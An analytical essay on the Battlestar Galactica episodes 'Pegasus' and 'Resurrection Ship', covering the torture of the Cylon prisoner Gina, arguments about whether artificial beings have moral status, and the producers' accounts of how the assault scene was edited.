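# Battlestar Galactica's "Pegasus" and the torture of the Cylon Gina

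## The series, the Cylons and Gina's story

"Pegasus" is the tenth episode of the second season of *Battlestar Galactica*, the 2004 science fiction series that Ronald D. Moore and David Eick produced for the American cable network Sci Fi. Anne Cofell Saunders wrote the episode, Michael Rymer directed it, and it first aired on September 23, 2005. In the episode, a warship's crew is holding a prisoner, known to viewers as Gina, who looks and behaves like a woman but is a manufactured being and an enemy agent. The crew has tortured and raped her. Her story continues through several later episodes, and viewers learned some of the best-known facts about her only from a television film in November 2007.

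### The Colonies and the Cylons

The humans of the series live on twelve planets, the Twelve Colonies. They built the Cylons, a race of robots, as servants. The Cylons rebelled, and a long war ended in a truce. After forty years of peace, the Cylons destroyed the Colonies in a surprise nuclear attack. The recap at the start of the first regular episode, in the University of Auckland recording, shows that the scientist Gaius Baltar had given a lover access to the Colonial defense systems and learned too late that she was a Cylon. The distributor's summary in Microsoft's *Battlestar Galactica* is a little hard on Baltar in blaming the defeat on his treachery alone.

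The aging Galactica, under Commander William Adama, seems to be the only large warship, or battlestar, to have survived. It escorts a convoy of civilian ships with fewer than 50,000 people aboard. Laura Roslin, the former secretary of education, is their president. Her vice president is Baltar, whose part in the disaster nobody suspects.

The lover was a humanoid Cylon. These later Cylons are flesh and blood, and nobody can tell them from humans by looking. They come in a limited number of models, each with many copies that share a face and body. The copies are separate individuals, with their own memories and sometimes opposed loyalties. Baltar's lover and Gina are both copies of Number Six, played by Tricia Helfer. Another Six, whom only Baltar can see and hear, follows him around and comments on what he does. Copies of Number Eight, played by Grace Park, go by the name Sharon. One Sharon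 served as a pilot on Galactica without knowing she was a Cylon, had an affair with the deck chief, Galen Tyrol, and died when a crew member shot her. The Sharon in "Pegasus" is a different copy, who became pregnant by Lieutenant Karl Agathon, known as Helo, and is now in Galactica's brig, where she helps her captors.

When a humanoid Cylon dies, her memories and personality pass into a new body if the right equipment is within range. The series calls this resurrection, or downloading. According to Battlestar Wiki, a fan-written encyclopedia, a Cylon cannot choose to die permanently, and other Cylons can withhold the new body only by moving the equipment away. Being killed would therefore ordinarily free a captive Cylon.

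Human characters in the series have two stock insults for Cylons. "Toaster" likens them to a kitchen appliance. It fits the metal soldiers best, but people use it for any Cylon. "Skin job" is for the humanoid models and implies that their skin covers a machine. Neither insult appears in the captions of the University of Auckland's *Pegasus* (2022), a recording of a New Zealand broadcast. The men who talk about the prisoners in this episode say "robot girl" or "it".

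### What happens in "Pegasus"

A large ship appears near the convoy. Adama takes it for a Cylon vessel and is about to flee when it answers with genuine Colonial codes. It is the battlestar Pegasus, under Admiral Helena Cain. Cain explains that her ship was docked for an overhaul when the Cylons attacked, and that she lost more than 700 of her crew and escaped by ordering a faster-than-light jump with no destination. The survivors are overjoyed. Battlestar Wiki's *Pegasus (episode)* notes that the newcomers add 1,752 people to the count of living humans, the only substantial rise in the series up to that point.

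An admiral outranks a commander, so Cain takes charge of both ships, and Adama accepts it. She tells him she doesn't want to interfere aboard Galactica, but soon transfers his son and his best pilot, Kara Thrace, to Pegasus. Over drinks, her second-in-command, Colonel Jack Fisk, tells his counterpart on Galactica that Cain shot Fisk's predecessor in front of the crew for refusing an order to attack, then laughs and says he was joking.

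Each ship has a Cylon prisoner. Adama reports that his has cooperated and has been an excellent source of intelligence, and Cain asks Baltar to examine hers. An officer takes him to the cell and warns him, "It killed seven of my crew." The captions don't name the speakers, but IMDb gives the line to Lieutenant Thorne, who runs the interrogations on Pegasus. In the cell, a Number Six lies shackled to the floor, silent and plainly the victim of long abuse. Baltar is badly shaken, but he gives Cain a clinical report. He says the prisoner has no serious head injury, so her condition must be psychological, and a Cylon mind must therefore give way under the same pressures as a human one. He tells Cain that she has used the stick and should now try the carrot, and she agrees without argument. The exchange shows that Cain knew of the mistreatment, but not how much of it she had ordered.

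Thorne goes to Galactica to question Sharon. Cain wants to know the function of a large, heavily guarded ship in the Cylon fleet that has been trailing the convoy. Sharon says she doesn't know, and Thorne hurts her. Meanwhile, drunken men from Pegasus boast to Galactica's crew about standing in line to rape their own prisoner, one of them twice, and reveal that Thorne means to do the same to Sharon. Helo and Tyrol hear this and run to the brig, where Thorne is assaulting her. In the 2005 broadcast, they reach her before the rape; in a longer cut on DVD, they interrupt it. Tyrol throws Thorne against a bulkhead and the impact kills him, which neither Tyrol nor Helo intended. The guards arrest them both.

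Adama wants a court-martial on Galactica. Cain has the men taken to Pegasus, hears the case herself within hours, and condemns them to death for murder and treason. Adama sends marines, escorted by fighters, to bring them back. Cain launches her own fighters, and the episode ends as the two groups close on each other. The first part of "Resurrection Ship" aired fifteen weeks later, on January 6, 2006.

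In that episode nobody fires. Thrace returns from an unauthorized flight with photographs of the mysterious ship, and Cain agrees to postpone the executions until the two battlestars have attacked the Cylon fleet together. The doctor has found that Sharon has a cracked rib but thinks her baby will be fine. Adama visits her in sickbay and apologizes for what happened aboard his ship. Fisk, no longer joking, reveals that Cain had found civilian ships after the attack, stripped them of parts and useful people, and left the other passengers stranded. She had two families shot when the people she had selected refused to go. Roslin persuades Adama that Cain will destroy him unless he kills her first, and Cain is also planning to have him killed. After they win the battle, each decides not to order the other's killing.

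### Gina's life in story order

The writers told Gina's story out of order. Most of its beginning comes from "Razor", a television film that Sci Fi showed on November 24, 2007. "The Plan", a 2009 film, includes an even earlier part. According to hobbyDB's *Gina Inviere*, she spends time with the future pilot Sharon two years before the attack and prepares her for a life among humans in which she will not remember being a Cylon.

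hobbyDB describes Gina's cover on Pegasus as a systems analyst from an outside firm, Integral Systems Engineering, who proposed a refit of the ship to the Ministry of Defense and worked out the details with Cain in person. Summaries often call her a network administrator instead. Gina and Cain became lovers. Inviere, the surname Gina used, means "resurrection" in one of the Colonies' old languages.

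The critic Abigail Nussbaum, reviewing the film for Strange Horizons, points out that Pegasus escaped the Cylon attack because its computer network was down for repairs that Gina was making. Nussbaum considers this a plot hole, and the criticism seems fair, since it means the Cylon agent on board accidentally saved the ship by doing her cover job.

Gina stayed in the crew after the attack and kept working for the Cylons. She was exposed during a raid on a Cylon staging area, the same operation where Cain shot her own second-in-command. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Helena Cain*, Gina shut down the main guns and let Cylon soldiers board, and many of the crew died. A young officer, Kendra Shaw, identified her as a Cylon in the command center. Gina killed two marines and aimed at Cain, who was helpless. She hesitated, and Shaw knocked her unconscious.

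The number of deaths Gina is responsible for is uncertain. Thorne's count of seven may cover only the people she killed directly, though in the film she kills just the two marines. Nussbaum puts the losses of the whole raid at 800 and blames Cain for them, because Cain insisted on attacking a minor target despite facing a far stronger force than she had expected. Gina's sabotage surely accounts for some of the 800, but nobody in the story says how many.

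Cain then handed the prisoner to Thorne. In "Razor" she gives him free rein, and the Battlestar Galactica Wiki, a separate fan site, describes her order as an attempt to find out whether a Cylon was open to emotional trauma. On that reading, the crew's treatment of Gina was partly an experiment, and Baltar's clinical report in "Pegasus" gave Cain the result. The treatment was also revenge, since according to Battlestar Wiki, Cain's love turned to hatred and scorn once she learned that her lover was a Cylon. Nussbaum judges that the Cylon attack, the raid and Gina's exposure all fall within about a week, and Cain says in "Resurrection Ship" that six months have passed since the attack, so Gina must have spent most of that time in the cell.

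Viewers in September 2005 knew almost none of this. "Pegasus" showed the state of the prisoner's body but identified her only as a Six (the makers supplied the name Gina outside the episode). An officer said she had killed seven people, and the men who had raped her boasted about it. Her mission, her sabotage, her months in the crew and her affair with Cain appeared only later, as did any scene of Cain giving the order. The first hint of a personal betrayal came in January 2006, when Cain stood over the prisoner and recalled how she used to sit in the mess, eat the crew's food and listen to their stories. Fans had already guessed at the affair, and Nussbaum says they had treated it as fact almost since "Pegasus" first aired. She also thinks the film did little with it, as the two women hardly share a scene. Judgments of Cain and Gina from 2005 therefore rest on different evidence from those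 made after 2007.

Gina speaks for herself in "Resurrection Ship". In Part 1, as captioned in the University of Auckland's *Resurrection Ship* (2022), Baltar has got her to eat. Cain comes in, asks whether he can get "it" to roll over or beg, and attacks her. After Cain leaves, Gina asks Baltar to kill her. He brings her clean clothes and asks about her past. She tells him that she knew what she was, and that she was a soldier who carried out her mission. She had expected the crew to kill her afterwards, so that she would wake in a new body, but they kept her alive.

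Now she wants to die and not wake up. When Baltar reminds her that a Cylon can't, she points to the photographs of the mysterious ship. The Cylons are too far from home for ordinary downloading, so they have brought the apparatus with them on this resurrection ship. If the humans destroy it, every Cylon who dies in that region will stay dead. Thorne had tried to get this information from Sharon by force and failed. Gina gives it up after receiving food, clothing and some kindness, but mainly because she can't die permanently while the ship exists.

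The attack succeeds in Part 2. According to the University of Auckland's *Resurrection Ship* (2022), Gina tells Baltar that she is ready. He distracts the guard, and she kills the guard and takes his gun. She then begs Baltar to shoot her, because her religion counts suicide as a sin. He refuses, tells her that she needs justice, and offers to hide her. After the victory, Cain returns to her quarters and finds Gina waiting. Gina asks Cain whether she can roll over or beg, and Cain swears at her. Gina replies, "You're not my type," and shoots her dead. The reply was a grim joke in 2006, and "Razor" later added to its meaning by establishing that the two had been lovers.

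After Cain dies, Helo and Tyrol go free and Adama takes command of both battlestars. Gina hides on Cloud Nine, a luxury liner in the civilian fleet. In "Epiphanies", which first aired on January 20, 2006, she belongs to Demand Peace, an underground movement that wants to end the war with the Cylons and bombs a fuel refinery ship to press that demand. According to the Battlestar Galactica Wiki, she founded the movement. Baltar visits her in secret. She rejects his advances and invites him to join the movement, but he declines. Later, convinced that Roslin will never trust him, he sends Gina a nuclear warhead that Adama had given him for research.

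Gina detonates the warhead in "Lay Down Your Burdens, Part II", the season finale of March 10, 2006. Baltar has won the presidency by promising to settle a bleak planet, New Caprica. Gina tells him she will not go, and they sleep together for the first time. Battlestar Wiki's *Gina Inviere* describes her sitting on the floor of her room in front of the warhead, crying quietly until it goes off, while Baltar takes the oath of office elsewhere.

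The explosion destroys Cloud Nine and at least three nearby ships according to Battlestar Wiki's *Lay Down Your Burdens, Part II*, or at least two according to the fan site PopApostle. The episode gives no death toll. Battlestar Wiki calculates from the population figures that between 5,700 and 6,200 people died in the blast or during the hard year that followed, but it can't separate the two. A year after the explosion, a Cylon fleet a little over a light year away detects the radiation, finds New Caprica and occupies it.

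Gina seems to have got the permanent death she wanted. However, "The Plan" (2009) placed another resurrection ship near the human fleet shortly before the explosion, so she might have been resurrected. Battlestar Wiki suggests that the ship had moved out of range by then, and adds that the writers' comments indicate she is permanently dead.

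## How the scenes treat the moral status of a Cylon

The characters in "Pegasus" and "Resurrection Ship" mostly show whether they think Gina has moral status by what they call her and how they treat her, and nobody debates the question at length. If she has moral status, her interests count for their own sake, and others can therefore wrong her.

### "It" and "she"

Cain says "it" from the start, when she asks Baltar to examine her prisoner, although Adama has just called his own prisoner "she". In the University of Auckland captions, the Pegasus men who boast about the rapes also say "she" and "her", so the pronoun doesn't depend only on the speaker's ship. Baltar says "she" in the cell and "it" when he reports to Cain shortly afterwards. He has learned nothing in between that would make Gina less of a person, so he seems to be copying Cain's usage.

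Cain doesn't consistently call Gina a thing either. In Part 1 of "Resurrection Ship", she complains that "this thing" used to eat with her crew, then turns to Gina and asks, "Didn't you?" In the University of Auckland captions, she addresses Gina as "you" for the rest of the outburst. Battlestar Wiki's article on *Razor* describes how Cain came to use the phrase "this thing". Gina had greeted Cain with a kiss in front of the senior staff. During the Cylon raid, a security camera showed a dead Cylon with Gina's face, and Cain told the guards to take "this thing" off the bridge. Cain had learned what Gina was and which side she was on, but Gina herself hadn't changed.

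In *Tortured logic*, an essay on torture in television drama, Pinedo (2010) suggests that the men's enjoyment of the rapes shows they also saw the prisoners, on some level, as women. The men's feminine pronouns for the prisoners fit that reading, but pronouns are weak evidence of a speaker's considered view, since one of the two seconds-in-command calls Galactica "she" in the same episode. Helo, who faces execution for defending Sharon, tells Tyrol that he is in love with a woman he knows isn't a woman.

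### Baltar in the cell

Gina seems to have no lines in "Pegasus", so viewers have to judge her mind from her body and behavior. They can also compare her with the Six whom only Baltar can see, who has the same face but is healthy and well dressed. This Six walks in beside him and cries out that the prisoner is her. Baltar covers his face with a handkerchief. He starts an examination and takes the prisoner's voluntary eye movements as a sign of conscious thought. The imaginary Six begs him to stop being a scientist and look at the abused woman in front of him. He answers that he must understand the prisoner before he can help her. His method is cold, but it produces better evidence than the imaginary Six's plea that the prisoner is conscious despite her stillness.

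Baltar comes back with food and sends the guard out. He promises Gina that the food isn't a trick and that he won't take it away at the last second, which suggests he thinks her captors have done this to her. Then, expecting no answer, he talks about a woman he knew on Caprica before the attack, who turned out to be a Cylon and whom he still loves. "And she looks exactly like you," he says. Gina reaches for the food. A hungry animal would do the same, so the gesture alone shows only need. But she makes it in response to the monologue as well as the food, which suggests she may understand him and have decided to risk believing him.

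Baltar's kindness to Gina is real, but it depends on her resemblance to the imaginary Six. In Part 1 of "Resurrection Ship" he tells the imaginary Six that he used to buy two tickets for ball games, one for himself and one for her. In Part 2 he tells Gina the same story while the imaginary Six pleads with him not to. He is offering Gina another woman's place in his life, though this is still far kinder than Cain's treatment of her.

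A critic in Strange Horizons observes that viewers can guess at once what the crew has done to the catatonic prisoner, and regrets that the series relied on stock images for such a sensitive subject. The critic raises the possibility of showing an abused man instead. The series had already shown a male Cylon being tortured, in an episode important to the argument below.

### The boasts and the second cell

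The rapes of Gina happen off screen. As the men from Pegasus describe them, the picture cuts to Thorne's interrogation of Sharon, then back to the men, who wonder whether he will give them a turn with "this one, too". The cuts show viewers the sort of thing the men did to a stranger happening to a character they have known for a season and a half. They also show that interrogation was no excuse for the men who lined up to rape Gina, since, unlike Thorne, they had no questions to ask.

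One of the Pegasus crewmen remembers that Gina just lay there with a "blank look". Someone who believed that Cylons were empty machines could take that look as proof that she experienced nothing, but Baltar has seen it too and diagnosed trauma.

Women in the group get up and leave during this talk. Somebody says "Do you mind?" and is jeered. Leaving shows disapproval of the men, but the women could be disgusted by men who brag about rape without holding any view on Cylons. The rescue doesn't show a general objection to torturing Cylons either, because Helo loves Sharon and Tyrol loved another copy of her. They have already heard what the crew did to Gina, and they run when they learn that Sharon is next. In these three episodes, Baltar is the only person from Galactica who does anything for Gina, and Adama apologizes in sickbay only to Sharon.

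Pinedo thinks the audience can't dehumanize Sharon as Cain's men do, because the writers had developed her so fully. That is plausible, and the editing strongly discourages viewers from dehumanizing her, but the scene can't prove how audiences respond. It also can't establish what Moore intended, which is better judged from his own statements.

### "You can't rape a machine"

The closest thing to a defense of the crew comes in Part 2 of "Resurrection Ship", when Colonel Fisk finds two Pegasus crewmen beating Helo and Tyrol in their cell. He tells the crewmen that they seem to be treating the two men like Cylons, and that this is a serious crime. Helo thanks him, but Fisk doesn't want thanks because he owes Thorne his life. Helo says that Thorne was trying to rape a prisoner, and Fisk replies, "You can't rape a machine, Lieutenant."

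Fisk implies that because Cylons are machines and nobody can wrong a machine, neither Thorne nor the men in the line wronged anyone. This follows only if "machine" means the same thing in both claims, and it doesn't seem to. Cylons are machines in the sense that they are artificial, but the claim that nobody can wrong a machine is convincing for machines with no inner life, such as pumps or toasters. Fisk needs a further premise, that nothing artificial can have a mind, and he gives no reason to believe it.

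The crew's own conduct is also evidence against Fisk's view. Doux Reviews' *Admiral Cain*, a viewer's write-up of the episode, calls his reasoning faulty because the crew was using rape as torture, which wouldn't affect Gina if she really were a machine. The film "Razor" made this objection much stronger, because in it Cain wants Thorne to use pain, degradation, fear and shame. A fairly simple creature might feel pain, but fear requires some grasp of what may happen next, and shame requires a sense of oneself and of how one appears to others. By choosing shame, Cain is assuming that Gina has a fairly complex mind.

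There is a good reply to this, and a character on Galactica had made it a season earlier.

### Leoben and the programmed response

In "Flesh and Bone", the eighth episode of the first season, searchers find the humanoid Cylon Leoben Conoy on a civilian ship. Adama wants him destroyed, but Roslin insists on an interrogation, which Kara "Starbuck" Thrace conducts. Leoben tells her that he has hidden a nuclear warhead in the fleet that will go off in just under nine hours. The story is therefore a ticking-bomb scenario, the hypothetical case in which torturing a captive is the only way to stop an imminent attack.

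Thrace notices that Leoben sweats. She eats a meal in front of him, lets him finish it, and then has the guards beat him. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Flesh and Bone*, she reasons that his programming makes him act completely like a human, so he will have to react like one and talk when the pain is bad enough. When the beating fails, she sends the guards out. Leoben snaps his chains and pins her to the wall, but he doesn't kill her, though he could. She then has his head held under water for longer and longer periods, convinced that he is too far from other Cylons to download if he drowns. Pinedo quotes her justification to Roslin: "It's a machine, sir. There's no limit to the tactics I can use."

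On this view, torture works on a Cylon much as a password works on a computer. A designer who wants a convincing human must build something that screams and begs when people hurt it, so the screaming is evidence only of good design. Fisk's claim could then still be true, and Cain could order the use of fear and shame without contradicting herself, because she would be choosing inputs known to produce certain outputs.

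Baltar's advice about the carrot fits the same view. He speaks of a Cylon "consciousness", but in effect he tells Cain to treat the prisoner as if she were human because she "can be manipulated" like one and kindness will get results. Cain accepts the advice at once because it doesn't require her to concede anything about the prisoner's moral status. She attacks Gina on her next visit to the cell, which shows that her view hasn't changed.

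No evidence could count against Thrace's reasoning, because a perfect imitation would also do whatever Leoben or Gina does. Nobody feels a stranger's pain either, but people recognize it because the stranger has a similar body and behaves in similar ways. Both are true of humanoid Cylons. The doctor who finds Sharon's cracked rib tells her that it will "hurt like hell for a while", as he would tell anybody. The remaining difference is that somebody made Sharon, and Thrace would have to explain why that should outweigh the similarities.

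A cruder version of the reply, that Gina is putting on an act to win sympathy, is easier to test. The plot gives it some support, since Baltar's sympathy gets her out of the cell and she then kills Cain. But she also tells an enemy what the resurrection ship is for, which makes it a target, and during the battle Baltar hears that tens of thousands of Cylons are about to die. An agent still loyal to her mission would not sacrifice so many Cylons for a guard's pity.

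Roslin arrives, stops the torture, and gets Leoben to admit that there is no bomb. She then has him thrown out of an airlock over Thrace's objection. Thrace began by telling him that he had software where a human has a soul, but that night she prays for his soul. Hours of watching him suffer have made her theory hard for her to believe, though nobody has refuted it and she has learned nothing new about Cylon engineering.

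### Revenge on a thing

Pinedo finds Cain more honest than Fisk, because Cain justifies the torture as revenge for the hundreds of crew who died after Gina's sabotage. But revenge requires somebody to blame, and Cain accuses Gina of pretending to be a friend. A defender of Cain could compare her rage to kicking a car that won't start, which is understandable and isn't evidence about the car, but the comparison fails because a car can't pretend. Cain blames Gina as a traitor to justify revenge, while treating her as a thing whenever anyone questions the methods.

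This shows that Cain contradicts herself, but it doesn't prove that Gina is a responsible agent, because Cain could resolve the contradiction by giving up the revenge. Gina's description of herself as a soldier with a mission is better evidence. Baltar had offered her an excuse by asking whether she was a sleeper agent, like the Sharon who served as a pilot on Galactica and shot Adama. Gina neither denies the act nor blames her programming. If she is right about herself, her captors had grounds to try her for what she did, which also means that they could wrong her by mistreating her.

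In "Razor", Gina hesitates when she has Cain at gunpoint, which Battlestar Wiki reads as a sign that her feelings for Cain may have been genuine. The film doesn't explain the hesitation, but it fits an agent with divided loyalties better than a weapon carrying out instructions.

### What cruelty does to the cruel

A critic can also condemn the crew without deciding whether Gina has a mind. The philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that humans owed no duties directly to animals, but he condemned cruelty to them because it dulls the sympathy people need in dealing with each other. By the same reasoning, the men of Pegasus would be wrong to torture Gina even if Fisk were right about Cylons.

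Pinedo concludes that brutality "corrupts and propagates", and counts the treatment of the civilian ships as part of the pattern. The story gives this idea some support. While beating Helo and Tyrol, one of the crewmen recalls Thorne's tip that a blow to the gut does damage without leaving a mark, and remarks on what a man can do with a bar of soap and a towel. The crewmen have learned an interrogator's methods and now use them on fellow humans. But the chronology of "Razor" makes it harder to include the civilian ships in the pattern. Cain shot her second-in-command before anyone had exposed Gina, and she was called away to deal with the civilian convoy just as Thorne first entered Gina's cell, so months of torturing a Cylon were not what had hardened her.

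Adama's best-known line in these episodes is close to Kant's argument. Before the battle, he has Sharon brought to him and asks why the Cylons hate humans so much. She reminds him of a speech in which he said that humanity never asked itself why it deserved to survive, and adds, "Maybe you don't." After the victory, with Thrace waiting for the signal to shoot Cain, he calls off the killing: "It's not enough to survive. One has to be worthy of surviving." He acts on a moral question raised by a Cylon prisoner, a kind of respect that nobody on Pegasus shows. But he spares Cain, and his line concerns what humans should be. He says nothing about what they owe to Gina, who is still a captive on Cain's ship as far as he knows.

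Jason Blahuta borrows the line for his chapter on Machiavelli in Eberl (2008), *Battlestar Galactica and Philosophy*. He thinks the tension between surviving and deserving to survive will last as long as civilization does, since every nation has something shameful in its past. A 2009 commentary on the series from IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, argues more practically that treating even synthetic life with kindness and respect is a crucial step in preventing an endless cycle of violence. That reason would also hold if kindness only kept dangerous machines calm.

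All these arguments leave Gina's own moral status undecided. If cruelty is wrong only because of its effects on the people who commit it or on later human victims, then torturing a very lifelike doll could be just as wrong as torturing Gina, and her suffering would not be part of the reason. These arguments therefore can't fully explain what is wrong with torturing her.

### Cylons as persons

Robert Arp and Tracie Mahaffey take up the question directly in their chapter of the same book. A person, as they use the word, is a bearer of rights and responsibilities, and they point out that societies have at various times denied this standing to women, children and slaves. They propose five capacities that a being must have to count as a person, and they argue that Cylons in general have them all. They use Gina only for the second, but her story supplies material for the others:

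- Reason. Gina works out that her death will be final if the humans destroy the resurrection ship, and she tells Baltar what the ship does so that they will want to.
- Mental states such as beliefs, emotions and self-awareness. For Arp and Mahaffey, her plea for death shows the extent of her suffering, given how much pain a Cylon can normally bear.
- Language that does more than transmit information, as a bee's dance does. When Gina asks Cain whether she can roll over or beg, she is throwing Cain's own words back at her, and the insult depends on both of them remembering.
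- Relationships with other persons. She has them with Cain and Baltar, and later with the members of Demand Peace.
- Moral responsibility, as a free being who could have done otherwise. After the battle she wants to die and has a gun, but she believes suicide is a sin and holds back.

The last is the weakest, since no scene can show that a character could have done otherwise. Arp and Mahaffey set aside the question of whether Sharon has free will. They also infer experience from behavior rather quickly. They write that a being with all these traits "apparently has mental states" and is a person, whether it is biological or mechanical. At the start of "Flesh and Bone", Thrace would accept that a Cylon has these traits but dispute that they show it has mental states.

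After establishing that Cylons are persons, they conclude that Cylons must answer for the murder of billions, which is an odd conclusion for readers who come to the chapter from "Pegasus". They say much less about what humans owe Cylons. Their test is also stricter than a case against Gina's torturers requires. A human baby can't reason or take responsibility, but people can still wrong one. If Gina can suffer, that is enough to give her moral status, and the other four capacities affect what else she might be owed, such as a trial.

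### Death, copies and memory

Resurrection complicates the harm, because killing a Cylon doesn't normally end her life. In another chapter of the book, Amy Kind asks what makes a Cylon the same Cylon over time. The answer must be psychological continuity, a chain of memories, intentions and character, since the old body is dead. The Cylons behave as if that were true. One kills herself repeatedly, sure that she will wake up. Another, Cavil, says that his first resurrection left him with a headache and that his third felt like a white-hot poker through the skull.

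A Cylon who can expect to wake up in a new body loses far less by being killed than a human does, but resurrection doesn't undo torture in the same way. If memory is what carries Gina from one body to the next, an ordinary Cylon death would have got her away from the crew and healed her bruises, but she would still remember the cell and what they did to her. When Baltar promises her that things will get better, she tells him that she doesn't want them to.

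The existence of other Sixes doesn't reduce the loss either. Kind treats Gina and Baltar's former lover as different Cylons who share a model, so neither can replace the other. This distinction is easy to forget. Lee Adama, the commander's son, once put a gun to the second Sharon's head for a shooting by another copy, and Pinedo, in an essay sympathetic to the Cylon prisoners, also blames her for that shooting.

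Kind also borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that survival can be a matter of degree, and imagines Cylons who lose a little more memory with each resurrection. For most of them this would be a defect, but a transfer that erased Gina's months in the cell might have been a mercy, even though she would have lost some part of who she was. Nobody in the story can offer her that, and she asks to die permanently.

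## What the makers said, and the two versions of the assault

Moore has given two answers about what Gina is. In his September 2005 podcast commentary on "Pegasus" for Sci Fi, transcribed by fans in Battlestar Wiki's *"Pegasus" Podcast*, he describes the prisoner as a real, flesh-and-blood woman. Four months later, in Battlestar Wiki's *"Resurrection Ship, Part II" Podcast*, he says that she seems in every way to be a person, "but she is a machine". He was commenting on Fisk's line about raping a machine, which he liked because it kept viewers from getting comfortable with their assumptions.

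### The 1978 story and the new prisoner

Moore had wanted to make this episode since he took on the series. The original *Battlestar Galactica* had a two-part story in 1978, "The Living Legend", in which Galactica meets a lost battlestar, Pegasus, under Commander Cain, played by Lloyd Bridges. Moore watched it in the eighth grade and remembered it better than any other episode. As Moore describes it, the old Cain is obsessed with attacking a Cylon base and destroys ships to force Adama into the attack, but he doesn't outrank Adama. Moore kept the unexpected arrival and the tougher commander and dropped nearly everything else, including Cain's daughter. He made the new Cain a fairly young woman and gave her the higher rank. He thought this made a better story because she could simply take the fleet.

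The blogger Siskoid points out that the old Cain was far more genial and that Galactica's crew admired him. Siskoid finds a closer model in "Equinox", a *Star Trek: Voyager* story about a lost ship whose crew has done better by behaving unethically.

The tortured captive was the new writers' idea, and Moore explains her mainly through Baltar. Baltar had never given himself to any woman, including the Six who wanted his love on Caprica. The writers wanted him to meet a copy of her who was no longer powerful or seductive, and to reach out to this copy because of what the crew had done to her. Moore calls the idea "twisted and true". Gina's injuries started out as a way to reveal something about Baltar, which may be why he does all the talking in her cell. Moore wrote the monologue about the woman on Caprica in one sitting, after earlier versions of the scene failed.

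The producers also had a practical reason for showing the healthy Six beside the injured one. Helfer looked so different as the injured Six that they worried viewers wouldn't recognize her, so they used visual effects to show that both were the same woman.

Moore didn't mean the sympathy for Gina to excuse what she had done. During the monologue he reminds listeners that she "wasn't just an innocent bystander" and had helped to kill men and women aboard Pegasus, which was partly why she was in the brig. In an early version of "Resurrection Ship", a much more frightening Gina killed almost everyone in Pegasus's command center, and Baltar telephoned Galactica from among the bodies. Moore dropped this because he thought it was over the top and hard to believe.

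Moore also says Cain is right in all her complaints about Galactica, which are that Adama's mutinous son commands the fighter pilots, that Thrace hits other officers, and that two of the crew have had affairs with Cylons. He says Rymer liked this most when he read the script. Moore held the story back until the middle of the second season so that viewers would think of Galactica's crew as family and flinch at hearing the truth about them. These complaints all concern discipline, though, and he doesn't say Cain is right about prisoners.

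### Gina's name

Some hostile fans of the 1978 series called the new one "GINO", for "Galactica in Name Only". Moore says in the podcast that the nickname always amused him, so he decided to call the tortured Six Gina. The transcript records him chuckling. According to Battlestar Wiki, nobody speaks the name on screen before "Razor", but fans and journalists picked it up from the podcasts.

The joke sits badly with the subject. Moore took a jibe at his own show and gave it to a character whom a ship's crew has raped and tortured. It sounds like a writers' in-joke that nobody thought through. A listener could hear it as a small revenge on the fans who coined the jibe, but nothing else Moore says supports such a harsh reading, since he takes Gina's story seriously and finds it moving. He doesn't mention the irony that the men of Pegasus treat her as a woman in name only.

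### From the script to the DVD

In the script, Helo and Tyrol reach Sharon just before Thorne can rape her. Rymer filmed a different outcome. Moore says they shot the whole rape, and that in one edit the two men arrived while it was happening. The producers went back to the scripted outcome for the broadcast, but the DVD used the one Rymer filmed.

Moore recalls that the director's cut was also a good 15 minutes too long. Sci Fi sometimes gave its series a 90-minute slot, but according to Battlestar Wiki's *Pegasus (Extended Version)*, that required six acts. "Pegasus" had five, one more than an ordinary episode. The producers cut the episode to about 44 minutes. The 59-minute extended version came out in Britain on August 28, 2006, and in the United States on September 19. An American DVD set from the previous December has only the broadcast version, because the distributor couldn't finish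 the longer one in time.

The rape was an alternative version of a scene that stayed in, and somebody rejected it because of what it showed, whereas the other missing scenes were cut for lack of room.

It is less clear who chose the averted version. In the podcast, Moore mentions a lot of controversy back and forth and says that "ultimately we opted" for it. In the DVD commentary, he and Eick say that they argued for the filmed version and that Sci Fi refused it. According to them, the network objected that the footage differed substantially from the script and was too controversial for television.

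Their accounts of the running time differ in the same way. In the podcast, Moore says "we compromised" on an hour because the material wouldn't stretch to 90 minutes. According to the DVD commentary, the producers asked for 90 minutes and the network refused. So "we" probably includes Sci Fi, which distributed the podcast and was still paying for the series. The DVD commentary isn't impartial either, since the DVD offered buyers what the network had left out. Still, the two accounts are compatible if Sci Fi refused and Moore was being tactful in 2005, which seems the most likely explanation.

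Battlestar Wiki gives a different account, in which Rymer, Grace Park and the rest of the cast devised the filmed rape, but the writers and producers still preferred the scripted scene. If Park helped devise the scene, that would matter in judging how the makers treated her. The wiki cites Moore's podcast for both claims, but neither appears in the transcript, which its transcribers mark as incomplete. Aaron Douglas, who played Tyrol, said in December 2005 that they had shot something much more graphic and that he understood why "they" hadn't used it, but he didn't say who "they" were.

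The quarrel was probably not bitter. Eick said in 2008 that the producers' worst disagreement with the network had been over "Flesh and Bone", and he otherwise praised Sci Fi for its boldness.

### What the extended version changes

The altered shots of the assault last only a few seconds. In the broadcast version, Helo and Tyrol look into the cell while Thorne is still undoing his trousers. In the extended version, he is already raping Sharon, and the camera stays outside the cell as they rush in. According to IMDb, the broadcast editing makes it clear that the men prevented the rape completely. Siskoid finds the longer version ambiguous on this point but "almost unbearable". Moore's account is imprecise. He says of the broadcast version that the rape is averted, and a few sentences later that the men come in "just as the rape is happening".

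In the broadcast version, Sharon's friends arrive in time, as viewers of adventure stories expect. In the extended version, they stop Thorne only after the rape has begun, so the rescue offers no comfort. This version also fits awkwardly with "Resurrection Ship, Part II", where Helo tells Fisk that Thorne was "trying" to rape a prisoner.

Sharon also shouts "I'll tell you!" in the extended version. Battlestar Wiki suggests that she may know what the mysterious Cylon ship is for and be giving in, or that she may be offering anything that will make Thorne stop. The second possibility is a standard reason for distrusting what people say under torture. It isn't clear from the scene which is right.

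Some of the scenes cut for time bear on the treatment of the prisoners as much as the assault does. In one, Baltar takes Cain to Sharon's cell and explains that Galactica's crew got Sharon to cooperate by treating her like a human being. Sharon tries to talk to Cain, but Cain ignores her, appalled at how well she is living. In the broadcast version, Cain has only Adama's word that decent treatment works. In the cut scene, she sees that it does before Thorne assaults Sharon, so it is harder to believe that she thought violence was necessary.

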